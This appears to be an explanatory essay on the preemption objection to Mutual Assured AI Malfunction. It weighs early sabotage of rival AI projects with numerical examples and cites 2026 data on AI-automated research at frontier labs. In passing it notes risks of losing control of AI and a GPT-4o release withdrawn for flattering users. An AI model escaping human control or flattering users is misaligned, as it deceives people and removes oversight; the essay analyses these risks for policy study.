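# The preemption objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

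## What is MAIM, and why might it encourage early attacks?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of how rival states could hold back one another's development of extremely powerful AI. Each state threatens to sabotage any foreign project that amounts to a bid for dominance, and none makes such a bid because each expects the others to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed the idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares AI training data. The name comes from Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first because the other could still retaliate. Critics object that the threat of sabotage could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent, because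 it gives states reasons to act early.

### From superintelligence to sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state close to building it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including countries that had no part in the decision. If the state keeps control, it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals can counter them. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize rivals' nuclear forces, for instance through sensors that find their submarines or a missile defence that stops their warheads. A rival cannot tell from outside whether the developer will keep control, but either outcome threatens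 the rival's survival and so gives it a reason to stop the project.

A state also needs the means to attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) list the weak points of a frontier AI project: billions of dollars' worth of hardware, datacentres too large and too hot to bury easily, fragile supply chains, and lax security at most of the companies involved. Fixing these would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on staying ahead. Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the US research organisation RAND, doubts that these projects are so vulnerable. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

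If both steps hold, a state that bids for dominance must expect its rivals to wreck the bid, which gives it much less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues offer this partly as a description, since they think the AI powers are already in a MAIM standoff, whether or not any government adopts it as doctrine. In an FAQ, they deny that they are calling for attacks. They recommend ways to keep the standoff from going wrong.

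### The ladder, the red line and the stabilising measures

In the MAIM proposal, a "maiming attack" is any attack on a rival's AI project, however mild or severe. The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, an ordered series of responses that both sides understand in advance, with four thresholds. The lowest is covert sabotage, which the attacker conceals, so the victim may not be sure anyone caused the trouble. The second is overt sabotage, which the attacker does not conceal. The third is a kinetic attack, which uses physical force against the project's facilities. The highest is broader hostilities, in which the conflict spreads past AI to other things the rival values. The lower rungs are meant to signal as well as destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a state using a limited intervention to show how alarmed it is and how much further it would go, while the rival still has time to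 back down.

An escalation ladder needs a red line that triggers the first step. The main candidate is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development in which AIs design the next generation of AIs. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from the use of AI to assist human researchers. They single it out partly because a developer that no longer depends on human researchers could expand its research effort fast enough to turn a few months' lead over a rival into superintelligence. For this reason, the present closeness of the United States and China does not reassure them. They also worry that humans would oversee very little of the process and might not be able to control the AIs it produced. They expect a recursion to take months to years to reach superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond, though David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks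 it might take only days to weeks.

Hendrycks and Khoja also do not insist on an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja read this as evidence that vague threats can deter. The evidence is fairly weak, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

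Around the ladder and the red line, the paper and the later reply set out a number of measures to steady the standoff:

- States communicate their escalation ladders clearly, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the opening of a war.
- They tie the threat of sabotage to concrete national security interests.
- They hold multilateral talks to clarify the red lines and to revise them as the technology changes.
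- They build AI datacentres far from population centres.
- They avoid hardening their projects (protecting them against sabotage, for example by burying or dispersing them) in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation.
- They give one another some view into their datacentres, with verification of locations and AI-assisted inspections.

Some of these measures, such as building datacentres in remote places, deliberately leave AI projects easy to hit. A strike on a remote datacentre would kill fewer people, which makes the threat of one easier to believe. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, writes that a state can discourage attacks by placing likely targets near civilians, because a strike there looks more likely to escalate.

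### Why MAD makes it safe to wait

Nuclear deterrence also depends on vulnerability, but of cities rather than weapons. If two states keep all their nuclear missiles in the open, whichever fires first can destroy the other's missiles on the ground and escape retaliation. Both governments know this, so in a crisis even one that badly wants peace has reason to fire first. Strategists call it crisis instability when each side gains by acting first once a crisis begins.

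Suppose instead that both states have a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Their warheads are on submarines and mobile launchers that an enemy cannot find all at once, so enough would survive a first strike. Either side's cities would still be exposed to those weapons, so firing first no longer prevents a devastating reply and gains nothing. Waiting also becomes safe, because a government that sees an ambiguous warning on its radar can hold its fire and still retaliate the next day if the warning turns out to be real.

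James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, would leave this arrangement intact. An attacker would need to be highly confident that it could destroy the opponent's whole force in an operation it could never test under real conditions. The opponent could add decoys, randomise its movements and find other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, a strategic monopoly is much harder to get than Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Some danger would remain because, as Mueller argues, leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, and a mistaken belief could set off an attack.

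A state enforces MAIM by attacking a rival's AI project before the project causes harm, whereas under MAD it retaliates afterwards. A state that waits until its rival has a working superintelligence may no longer be able to respond, so it must act on a forecast.

MAD and MAIM also deter in different ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, while deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. MAD is almost entirely punishment, because neither superpower could stop the other's missiles but each could make the other regret launching them. MAIM is mostly denial on the lower rungs of its escalation ladder. There the developer loses little more than its project or some months of progress, and heavier penalties come only towards the top. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, infer that the threat may give a determined developer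 little reason to stop, since a state that halts its own programme ends up in about the same place as one that loses its programme to sabotage.

Mazarr argues that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." In Mazarr's view, nuclear peace held because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM institutionalises first strikes. Mazarr grants that both superpowers explored first-strike weapons and doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, but says their senior leaders always recognised that large-scale nuclear strikes were futile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also use the Cold War as a model, and recommend making the AI sector resilient enough to withstand an attack.

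Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of the structural point but deny that it weakens their argument. They write that the parallel with MAD is "pedagogical" and that MAIM is a form of preemption, comparable to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It "doesn't depend on retaliation", they say, and the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible, because a developer that expects sabotage from somewhere already has a reason to hold back. The original paper was less consistent on this point, referring to "preventive sabotage" in its abstract and a "retaliatory" response in its conclusion.

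This seems to be a sufficient answer to the complaint that MAIM lacks a second strike, because MAIM never relied on retaliation. But the second strike also made it safe to wait in a nuclear crisis, so MAIM needs another way to make waiting safe. Hendrycks and Khoja look to the escalation ladder, the talks and the inspections to do this.

The LessWrong essay *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes a cruder version of the complaint. It denies that MAIM settles into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. If that means no equilibrium exists, the claim is too strong, at least for any finite version of the game, because John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise. The more useful worry is that the equilibrium might be one in which somebody attacks.

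### Preemptive or preventive?

Hendrycks has used both "preventive" and "preemptive" for the sabotage that MAIM threatens, but the words have different meanings. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives the usual definitions. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first than second. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A state attacks preventively when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects the balance of power to worsen and would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, is a classic case. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence, but usually not a preventive one.

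By these definitions, most maiming attacks would be preventive. A state training a powerful AI may have no plan to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare maiming to the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which looks more like the strike on Osirak than the 1967 war. They would answer that sole possession of superintelligence is an imminent threat to every other state, and that pursuing it can count as an act of war. RAND treats the two kinds of attack as ends of a continuum, which leaves some room for this reading. A developer that expected a maiming attack within days and hit the attacker's forces first would be acting preemptively in the strict sense.

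According to the same study, either kind of attack becomes more tempting as a state grows more certain of the threat or expects to gain more by moving first. Rivals will seldom be certain about an unfinished AI project, but the advantage of moving first could look enormous to a government that believes AI could bring a strategic monopoly.

### The closing window

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this temptation before they introduce MAIM. In their chapter on the threats that AI poses, they write that the mere pursuit of a superweapon could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes". They give two precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested attacking the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons before it could grow too strong. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. They add that leaders who face a rival's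 strategic monopoly may likewise turn to sabotage or to attacks on datacentres.

In both cases the opportunity to attack was temporary. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted roughly four years, according to Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, and after that a preventive war against the Soviet Union would have meant fighting a nuclear power. Neither attack took place. The precedents are good evidence that governments are tempted to attack early, but poor evidence that they do so. Israel did attack at Osirak, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

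The preemption objection concerns how this closing window for sabotage affects the incentives of both the leader and the laggard, the state whose AI project is behind. If sabotage works only while the leader's project is immature, the laggard may do better to strike early than to wait for proof, but it would have to decide when with poor information. Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism of MAIM, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is this lack of reliable observation. A leader that expects sabotage before it finishes has a motive to finish sooner, hide the work or fortify it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, a "dangerously unstable situation". Concealment can also give the laggard more to fear and so more reason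 to strike, which in turn gives the leader more reason to conceal.

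## Does the threat of sabotage reward a laggard for striking early?

A laggard that wants to enforce MAIM has to choose when to act. Attacking too soon may start a conflict over a project that would never have given anyone dominance, but if the laggard waits too long, it may no longer be able to stop the project. Several critics think poor information would make governments more likely to attack too soon.

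### Misreading a rival

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month as the MAIM proposal, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a government would struggle to tell when a rival's AI had reached the dangerous point. Each side would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw. The analysts warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

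Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers distinguishes two mistakes a government could make. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington would then carry out its sabotage plans without cause. In a false negative, American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture, and China would reach superintelligence unopposed.

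Chips, computing power and datacentres are the easiest things to watch from abroad. Arnold thinks they could give a misleading picture of progress, which also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, neither of which satellites can photograph. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after building it for much less than frontier models cost in the United States. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them. Intelligence agencies would also have to follow many labs, some with several sites. More intensive spying carries its own risks, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal the rival's technology.

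Missing a rival's breakthrough could mean permanent subordination, which is worse than a needless attack causing a crisis that the two sides might contain. A government that sees things this way will attack on fairly weak evidence. Arnold goes further and describes a "preemptive spiral", in which each side expects an attack as soon as the other suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first.

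The spiral is the weaker part of the argument, because wrecking a rival's datacentres does little to stop it from wrecking yours. Unlike a nuclear first strike, it leaves the rival's missiles and hackers in place. A defender of MAIM makes roughly this point in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of the proposal. A state would have to hit the rival's armed forces to protect its own project by attacking first, and that is a far bigger decision than sabotage. But a laggard that doesn't fear attack can still be tempted to strike early, because the two mistakes are not equally bad.

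### When is it better to wait?

A made-up example shows what the laggard's decision depends on. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the leader is about to break away. The laggard would lose 100 if the leader came to dominate it, and a strike would bring a loss of 10 from retaliation and other risks, whether or not it worked. A strike today would stop the project with probability 0.5. If the laggard waits, it learns for certain whether the leader is breaking away and strikes only if so, but the later strike is less likely to work. The values below compare each choice with never striking.

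| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 10 | 5 |
| Wait, if a later strike works with probability 0.4 | 0.3 × (0.4 × 100 − 10) | 9 |
| Wait, if a later strike works with probability 0.2 | 0.3 × (0.2 × 100 − 10) | 3 |

Waiting reduces the laggard's losses by 7 on average, because seven times out of ten it avoids a pointless strike that would have caused a loss of 10. But each 0.1 drop in the strike's chance of success adds 3 to those losses on average. The two effects balance when the later chance of success is about 0.27. A closing window is therefore not enough by itself to justify an early strike. In this example, waiting would have to cut the strike's chance of success by nearly half.

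The example favors waiting because it assumes that the laggard will learn whether the leader is breaking away. If waiting taught it nothing, a later strike with a 0.4 chance of success would be worth only 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 2, and striking now would be better even though the window was closing slowly. Arnold's doubts about observation therefore matter a great deal. A laggard that believed it had to act now or never would strike whenever it put the chance of a breakaway above 0.2. At that threshold, four out of five strikes would hit a leader that was not breaking away.

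### How much warning would a laggard get?

Hendrycks and Khoja's defence can be read as a set of claims about these numbers. They expect a recursion to take months to years, so the window should close slowly. They also think the low rungs of the escalation ladder would make waiting more informative, because a laggard can start with limited sabotage and see how the leader reacts. If the leader fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate or allow inspections, the laggard learns something about the leader's intentions before deciding on anything drastic. Finally, they argue that even ambiguous red lines deter, which would make a bid for dominance less likely.

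Low rungs make a first attack less dangerous, but they also reduce what the laggard loses by attacking. Suppose covert sabotage sets the laggard back 1 instead of 10 and works with probability 0.2. It is then worth 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 5, the same as the full strike in the example. A laggard would have good reason to carry out mild sabotage early and repeatedly.

Limited evidence from tabletop exercises suggests that low-level sabotage is safer than the RAND analysts feared, but less effective than Hendrycks and Khoja hope. David Abecassis describes these simulations of an AI race in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours an international halt to superintelligence development. In the exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis calls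 this dynamic stable. He also says he has yet to see an exercise in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. He admits that the sample is small, and players in a game don't face the pressures that a real government would.

A vague line can indeed restrain the side that might cross it. Oscar Delaney, one of the two critics of MAIM mentioned above, gives a good example in his later essay *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it expected no response. But the laggard still has to decide when to act, and a vague line doesn't help it do that.

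Abecassis doubts that there would be much warning. Even if a recursion took months, a red line at its start is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". A developer might let an AI write software on its own, which would be acceptable, and soon afterwards use the same system to build a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He also expects "salami slicing", in which the leader moves towards the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack.

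Inspections could help, but Abecassis thinks the argument for them is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, yet a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Rivals could monitor that more easily, but this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

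### Would anyone see the red line being crossed?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published estimates of how much of their own research AI now does, which provide a partial test. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, rates each kind of research task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Claude itself did the rating, using about 15,000 tasks from the company's internal records.

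OpenAI's numbers also show a rapid but uneven rise. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents produced. By October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

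A rival government reading all this would know that full automation was getting closer, and might have a rough idea of when to expect it. This warning supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. Recognising when a developer had reached full automation would be much harder. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks predicts that a recursion run by thousands of AIs would be "discernible". But OpenAI's agents already put in more working time than its researchers do, so an observer can no longer infer much from seeing a huge number of agents at work. A recursion would differ in that people had stopped making the remaining decisions, such as which ideas to pursue, and outsiders might see almost no sign of that change.

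Even people with inside access may find it hard to tell how far AI is speeding up a company's research. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to judge this, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. A foreign spy might get around the redactions but would still face the ambiguity. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that an explosive acceleration may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. It adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

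With this kind of warning, a laggard can see that its time to act is running out, but as the red line gets nearer, it may not learn whether the leader has crossed it by waiting longer. In the example, striking early looks best in that situation. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could plausibly drive states into early or mistaken escalation, though they think this is true of any race to superintelligence.

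### Would anyone strike at all?

Other critics worry instead that the laggard would do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a datacentre as unthinkable. To change its mind, a government would have to be very confident that superintelligence was a decisive weapon and that its rival was about to have it.

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that threats of retaliation could deter the saboteur. They cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If vague warnings like this deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they should also make China hesitate before hacking an American datacentre. Mazarr has another reason for doubt. He expects superintelligence to come through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields, so no single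 moment would bring one side complete victory. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts do not think such a moment is approaching.

Delaney later estimated probabilities for this question, with the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does carry them out, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM accurately describes what states will do.

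Though Delaney does not spell this out, his estimates also imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of effective Chinese attacks and about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. So a person can be quite sceptical of MAIM and still think that it, or the rivalry behind it, carries a serious risk of war. These estimates are one researcher's guesses, and small changes to them would shift the results considerably.

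Some of Delaney's reasons for restraint apply to particular weapons or countries. The United States apparently could not be sure that a strike by China's long-range missiles was non-nuclear, so a conventional attack on a datacentre in Virginia might look like the start of a nuclear war. China may also expect to catch up by copying American methods or stealing the models themselves, which would give it less need to attack. Russia has less hope of competing, which Delaney thinks could give it more reason to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such a state might even prefer a preventive war if it could neither disrupt nor steal its rivals' best models.

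The history of nuclear programmes gives the sceptics some support. The United States did not attack the Soviet, Chinese or North Korean programmes. In 1994 it considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery and the Americans held back. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The best-known preventive strikes were Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian sites in June 2025. All of them hit countries without nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so the cases in which nobody attacked are probably the better guide.

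They are a better guide to missile strikes than to hacking. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, is usually attributed to the United States and Israel, and it came long before either country was willing to bomb Iran's enrichment plants. Governments seem ready to use covert sabotage before they will use open force. But such sabotage may not achieve much. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

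Israel attacked the Osirak reactor before it started up, partly because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Iraq was still some way from having a bomb, but Israel's deadline was the point at which an attack would become unacceptable. This is very close to the closing window that critics of MAIM describe.

### Reluctant early, desperate late

The two criticisms can both be true of the same government, even though one predicts hasty attacks and the other predicts none, because a government that is reluctant to strike at first could become reckless later. Suppose the laggard fears escalation and so puts the harm from a strike at 30, instead of the 10 in the example. Striking now is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 30 = −15. Waiting, and striking only if its fears turn out to be justified, is worth 0.3 × (0.4 × 100 − 30) = 3, given a 0.4 chance that the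 later strike succeeds. The laggard should therefore wait, and it would rule out an attack altogether only if it put the harm above 40.

Most of the obstacles that Wildeford and Delaney describe could weaken over time. A government that dismisses superintelligence today may take it seriously after a few alarming demonstrations. Norms can shift too. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

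A late strike could be more violent than an early one. Covert sabotage takes time to prepare and only delays the leader's project, so a laggard that had ignored the problem for years might find that the mild options no longer worked. If it then panicked, it might start near the top of the escalation ladder, leaving the leader little time to back down.

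## Does the threat of sabotage push the leader to rush, hide or fortify?

A leader that expects sabotage can halt its project, carry on, or try to make the attack fail. Hendrycks and his co-authors want it to halt, or at least choose a less threatening way of developing AI. Several critics expect it to rush, hide or fortify its work instead, because halting may gain it very little.

### Is halting any better than an attack?

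Rehman and colleagues argue that halting its AI project would leave a state about as badly off as being attacked. If so, the state might as well carry on, since the attack may fail or never come.

A state that halts early loses somewhat less than one that continues and is sabotaged. It keeps the billions it would have spent and avoids the wider hostilities at the top of the escalation ladder. It may also gain a concession, since Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American AI projects would probably agree to limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown. The argument is therefore most convincing when the leader has already paid for most of its project, expects only covert sabotage, and has no deal on offer.

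David Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, thinks that sabotage would usually not even end the leader's programme. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore the last undamaged version. Malware that destroys hardware would have to reach many kinds of machine run by different organisations, and operators could cut the power before it spread. This fits the tabletop exercises he describes, in which sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either.

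Abecassis compares this delay with the stakes that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which range from permanent dominance to subjugation or destruction. A government that believed in those stakes would accept great risks, and losing a few months would hardly deter it. He allows that a cautious government might still stop if it thought failure very likely. But a saboteur who can only cause delay would have to deter the leader by threatening things it values outside AI. This is deterrence by punishment, which is usually less stable than deterrence by denial.

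If Abecassis is right that sabotage would delay the leader's project by some months but never stop it, sabotage is a poor deterrent, but it also gives the leader little reason to rush. A careful developer would still finish eventually, so it would gain little by trying to finish before the saboteur acts. It would have to worry only about a competitor that sabotage had slowed less, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence slows both sides.

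### Can the leader outrun the attack?

Mazarr argues that a side that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike, which would give it a veto over the whole MAIM strategy. If the leader believes this, the threat of sabotage gives it a reason to speed up, even though the threat is meant to slow it down, because finishing sooner shortens the time in which it can be attacked.

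Rushing would protect the leader only if the new system were useful for defence almost at once. It might find and block intruders in the developer's networks within days, but stopping missiles requires interceptors, which take time to build. Partly for this reason, Mazarr himself expects many of the benefits of advanced AI to take years to arrive, and he doubts development will finish on a single day. His argument works better against Hendrycks and Khoja, who think a recursion could carry one state far ahead of the others. A government that shared their view might hurry even if it was wrong about how safe it would be afterwards.

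Hendrycks and colleagues agree that haste is dangerous because a state rushing for superiority could lose control of its AI.

### When does rushing pay?

An invented example shows how sabotage could change the leader's choice. A careful project takes 12 months and has a 10% risk of ending in loss of control, while a rushed one takes 6 months and has a 20% risk. If sabotage ends projects at a constant rate of 10% a month, the chance that a project survives for *t* months is e^(−0.1*t*), or 0.30 for the careful project and 0.55 for the rushed one. The table gives the chance that the leader finishes and keeps control.

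| Hazard of sabotage | Careful project | Rushed project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% a month for both | 0.9 × e^(−1.2) = 0.27 | 0.8 × e^(−0.6) = 0.44 |
| 10% a month for the careful project, 30% for the rushed one | 0.9 × e^(−1.2) = 0.27 | 0.8 × e^(−1.8) = 0.13 |

Without sabotage, the leader does better to take its time. When both projects face the same 10% hazard, rushing is much better. Rushing becomes the better choice once the shared hazard passes about 2% a month, or roughly a one-in-five chance of losing the project over a year, so even a fairly weak threat could push a leader to rush.

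Rushing under threat of sabotage can leave a leader only slightly more likely to lose control than a careful leader that nobody threatens. At a 10% hazard, sabotage stops nearly half of rushed projects before they finish, so the rushing leader's chance of losing control is 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the careful one. But if the developers rebuild and keep rushing, that chance climbs back towards 0.20.

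The table also counts only successes, so it treats losing control as no worse for the leader than losing the project. Under the shared 10% hazard, a leader would still choose to be careful if it believed that losing control would be more than about twice as bad as success would be good.

The example also leaves out the choice to stop. Suppose that stopping and losing the project to sabotage are both worth zero, as Rehman and colleagues' argument suggests. The careful project is then worth starting unless losing control would be more than nine times as bad as success would be good. The hazard of sabotage doesn't change this threshold, because sabotage lowers the chances of success and of losing control in the same proportion. The threat affects how fast the leader goes, but it gives the leader no reason to stop unless an attack would leave it worse off than stopping.

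Formal models of the race differ on how attractive restraint could be. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. In Root's version, the United States and China sabotage each other, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes them compete harder. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or misaligned AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) allows from the start for the downsides of racing to outweigh the value of winning. It draws on work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who see the race as a trust dilemma, in which the main obstacle to restraint is doubt about whether the other side will hold back too.

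### Could a rival tell haste from care?

In the last row of the table, the rival attacks a rushed project more often than a careful one, and the leader again does better by being careful. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly propose that states tie their threats to especially risky paths, such as a recursion, so that a developer that refused to stop would still choose safer methods.

The rival must treat the two projects very differently to make care the leader's better choice. If the careful project faces a hazard of 10% a month, the rushed one must face more than about 18%. The rival could also leave the careful project alone and keep the hazard for the rushed one at 10%, which would make care the better choice, with 0.90 for care against 0.44 for rushing.

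But care is the leader's better choice only if the rival can tell a careful project from a rushed one. Suppose the rival judges the project afresh each month, and sets the hazard of attack at 30% if the project looks rushed and 10% if it looks careful. The rival's judgement must then be right about 80% of the time for the leader to do better by being careful. If it is less accurate, the leader does better to rush, because a careful project takes longer and so is exposed to too many mistaken attacks.

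Some signs of haste are public. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI companies typically report giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage thinks part of the change may come from more mature safety processes, so a short test doesn't prove haste. Many other checks happen inside the company, where even METR's evaluators found the pace of research hard to judge. If a rival could recognise a recursion, it would be a more distinctive sign than a skipped test.

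The rival must also be willing to spare a careful project, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even a superintelligence under the leader's control would threaten other states' survival. A rival that mainly feared domination might prefer to attack the careful project, because it is more likely to end in a superintelligence that the leader can use. Tying threats to a recursion could still work if the safer path were slow enough for the rival to keep up, as ordinary AI-assisted research might be. It would work much less well if the leader went carefully but still meant to reach superintelligence alone.

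### Rushing to build and rushing to deploy

A leader can rush development by spending less time on research and safety work. It can also rush deployment by using a finished system before anyone has tested it properly. The threat of sabotage most directly affects development, because the rival wants to destroy the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about a hurried bid is also mainly about development. Mazarr's argument covers both, since the leader would have to finish its system quickly and then immediately use it for defence.

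Most of Brundage's evidence is about deployment. One example is OpenAI's release of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. This is good evidence that commercial competition leads companies to cut corners, but none of these companies was responding to a threat to destroy its datacentres.

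*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a formal account of rushed deployment, beginning with a nuclear first strike for comparison. Let π be the probability that the strike succeeds, *D* the cost of disaster if it fails, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. A government that can survive by waiting should strike only if the prize is worth more than *V\**, where

π*V\** − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, so that *V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

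The worse the disaster, the larger the prize has to be to justify deploying. With π = 0.8 and *I* = 10, for instance, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises *V\** from 37.5 to 262.5. In the race to AGI, however, a state that waits suffers the same disaster if the other side's system goes wrong. The expected loss is then the same whether a state deploys or waits, so fear of disaster no longer deters anyone from deploying.

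The model assumes that a state that waits cannot affect the chance of a catastrophe. Under MAIM, such a state could do so by sabotaging its rival's project. The result therefore helps explain why states might deploy AI recklessly when they cannot stop one another, but it is little evidence of how a threat of sabotage would change their behaviour.

In her chapter of the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps doubts that speed is the main danger. She argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during the long, murky period before AGI arrives, so a faster race could be safer if rivals could follow its progress. To do so, they would need information such as test results, the scale of training runs and energy use. A leader that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide this information, because it would help an attacker choose what to attack and when.

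### Hiding, burying and threatening retaliation

Delaney notes that if American leaders expected China to attack and expected to back down themselves, their best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a more defiant alternative to MAIM, in which the United States would fortify its AI projects, make its progress hard for China to judge, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks well-coordinated red lines and escalation ladders. It would also keep open the chance of a decisive American victory.

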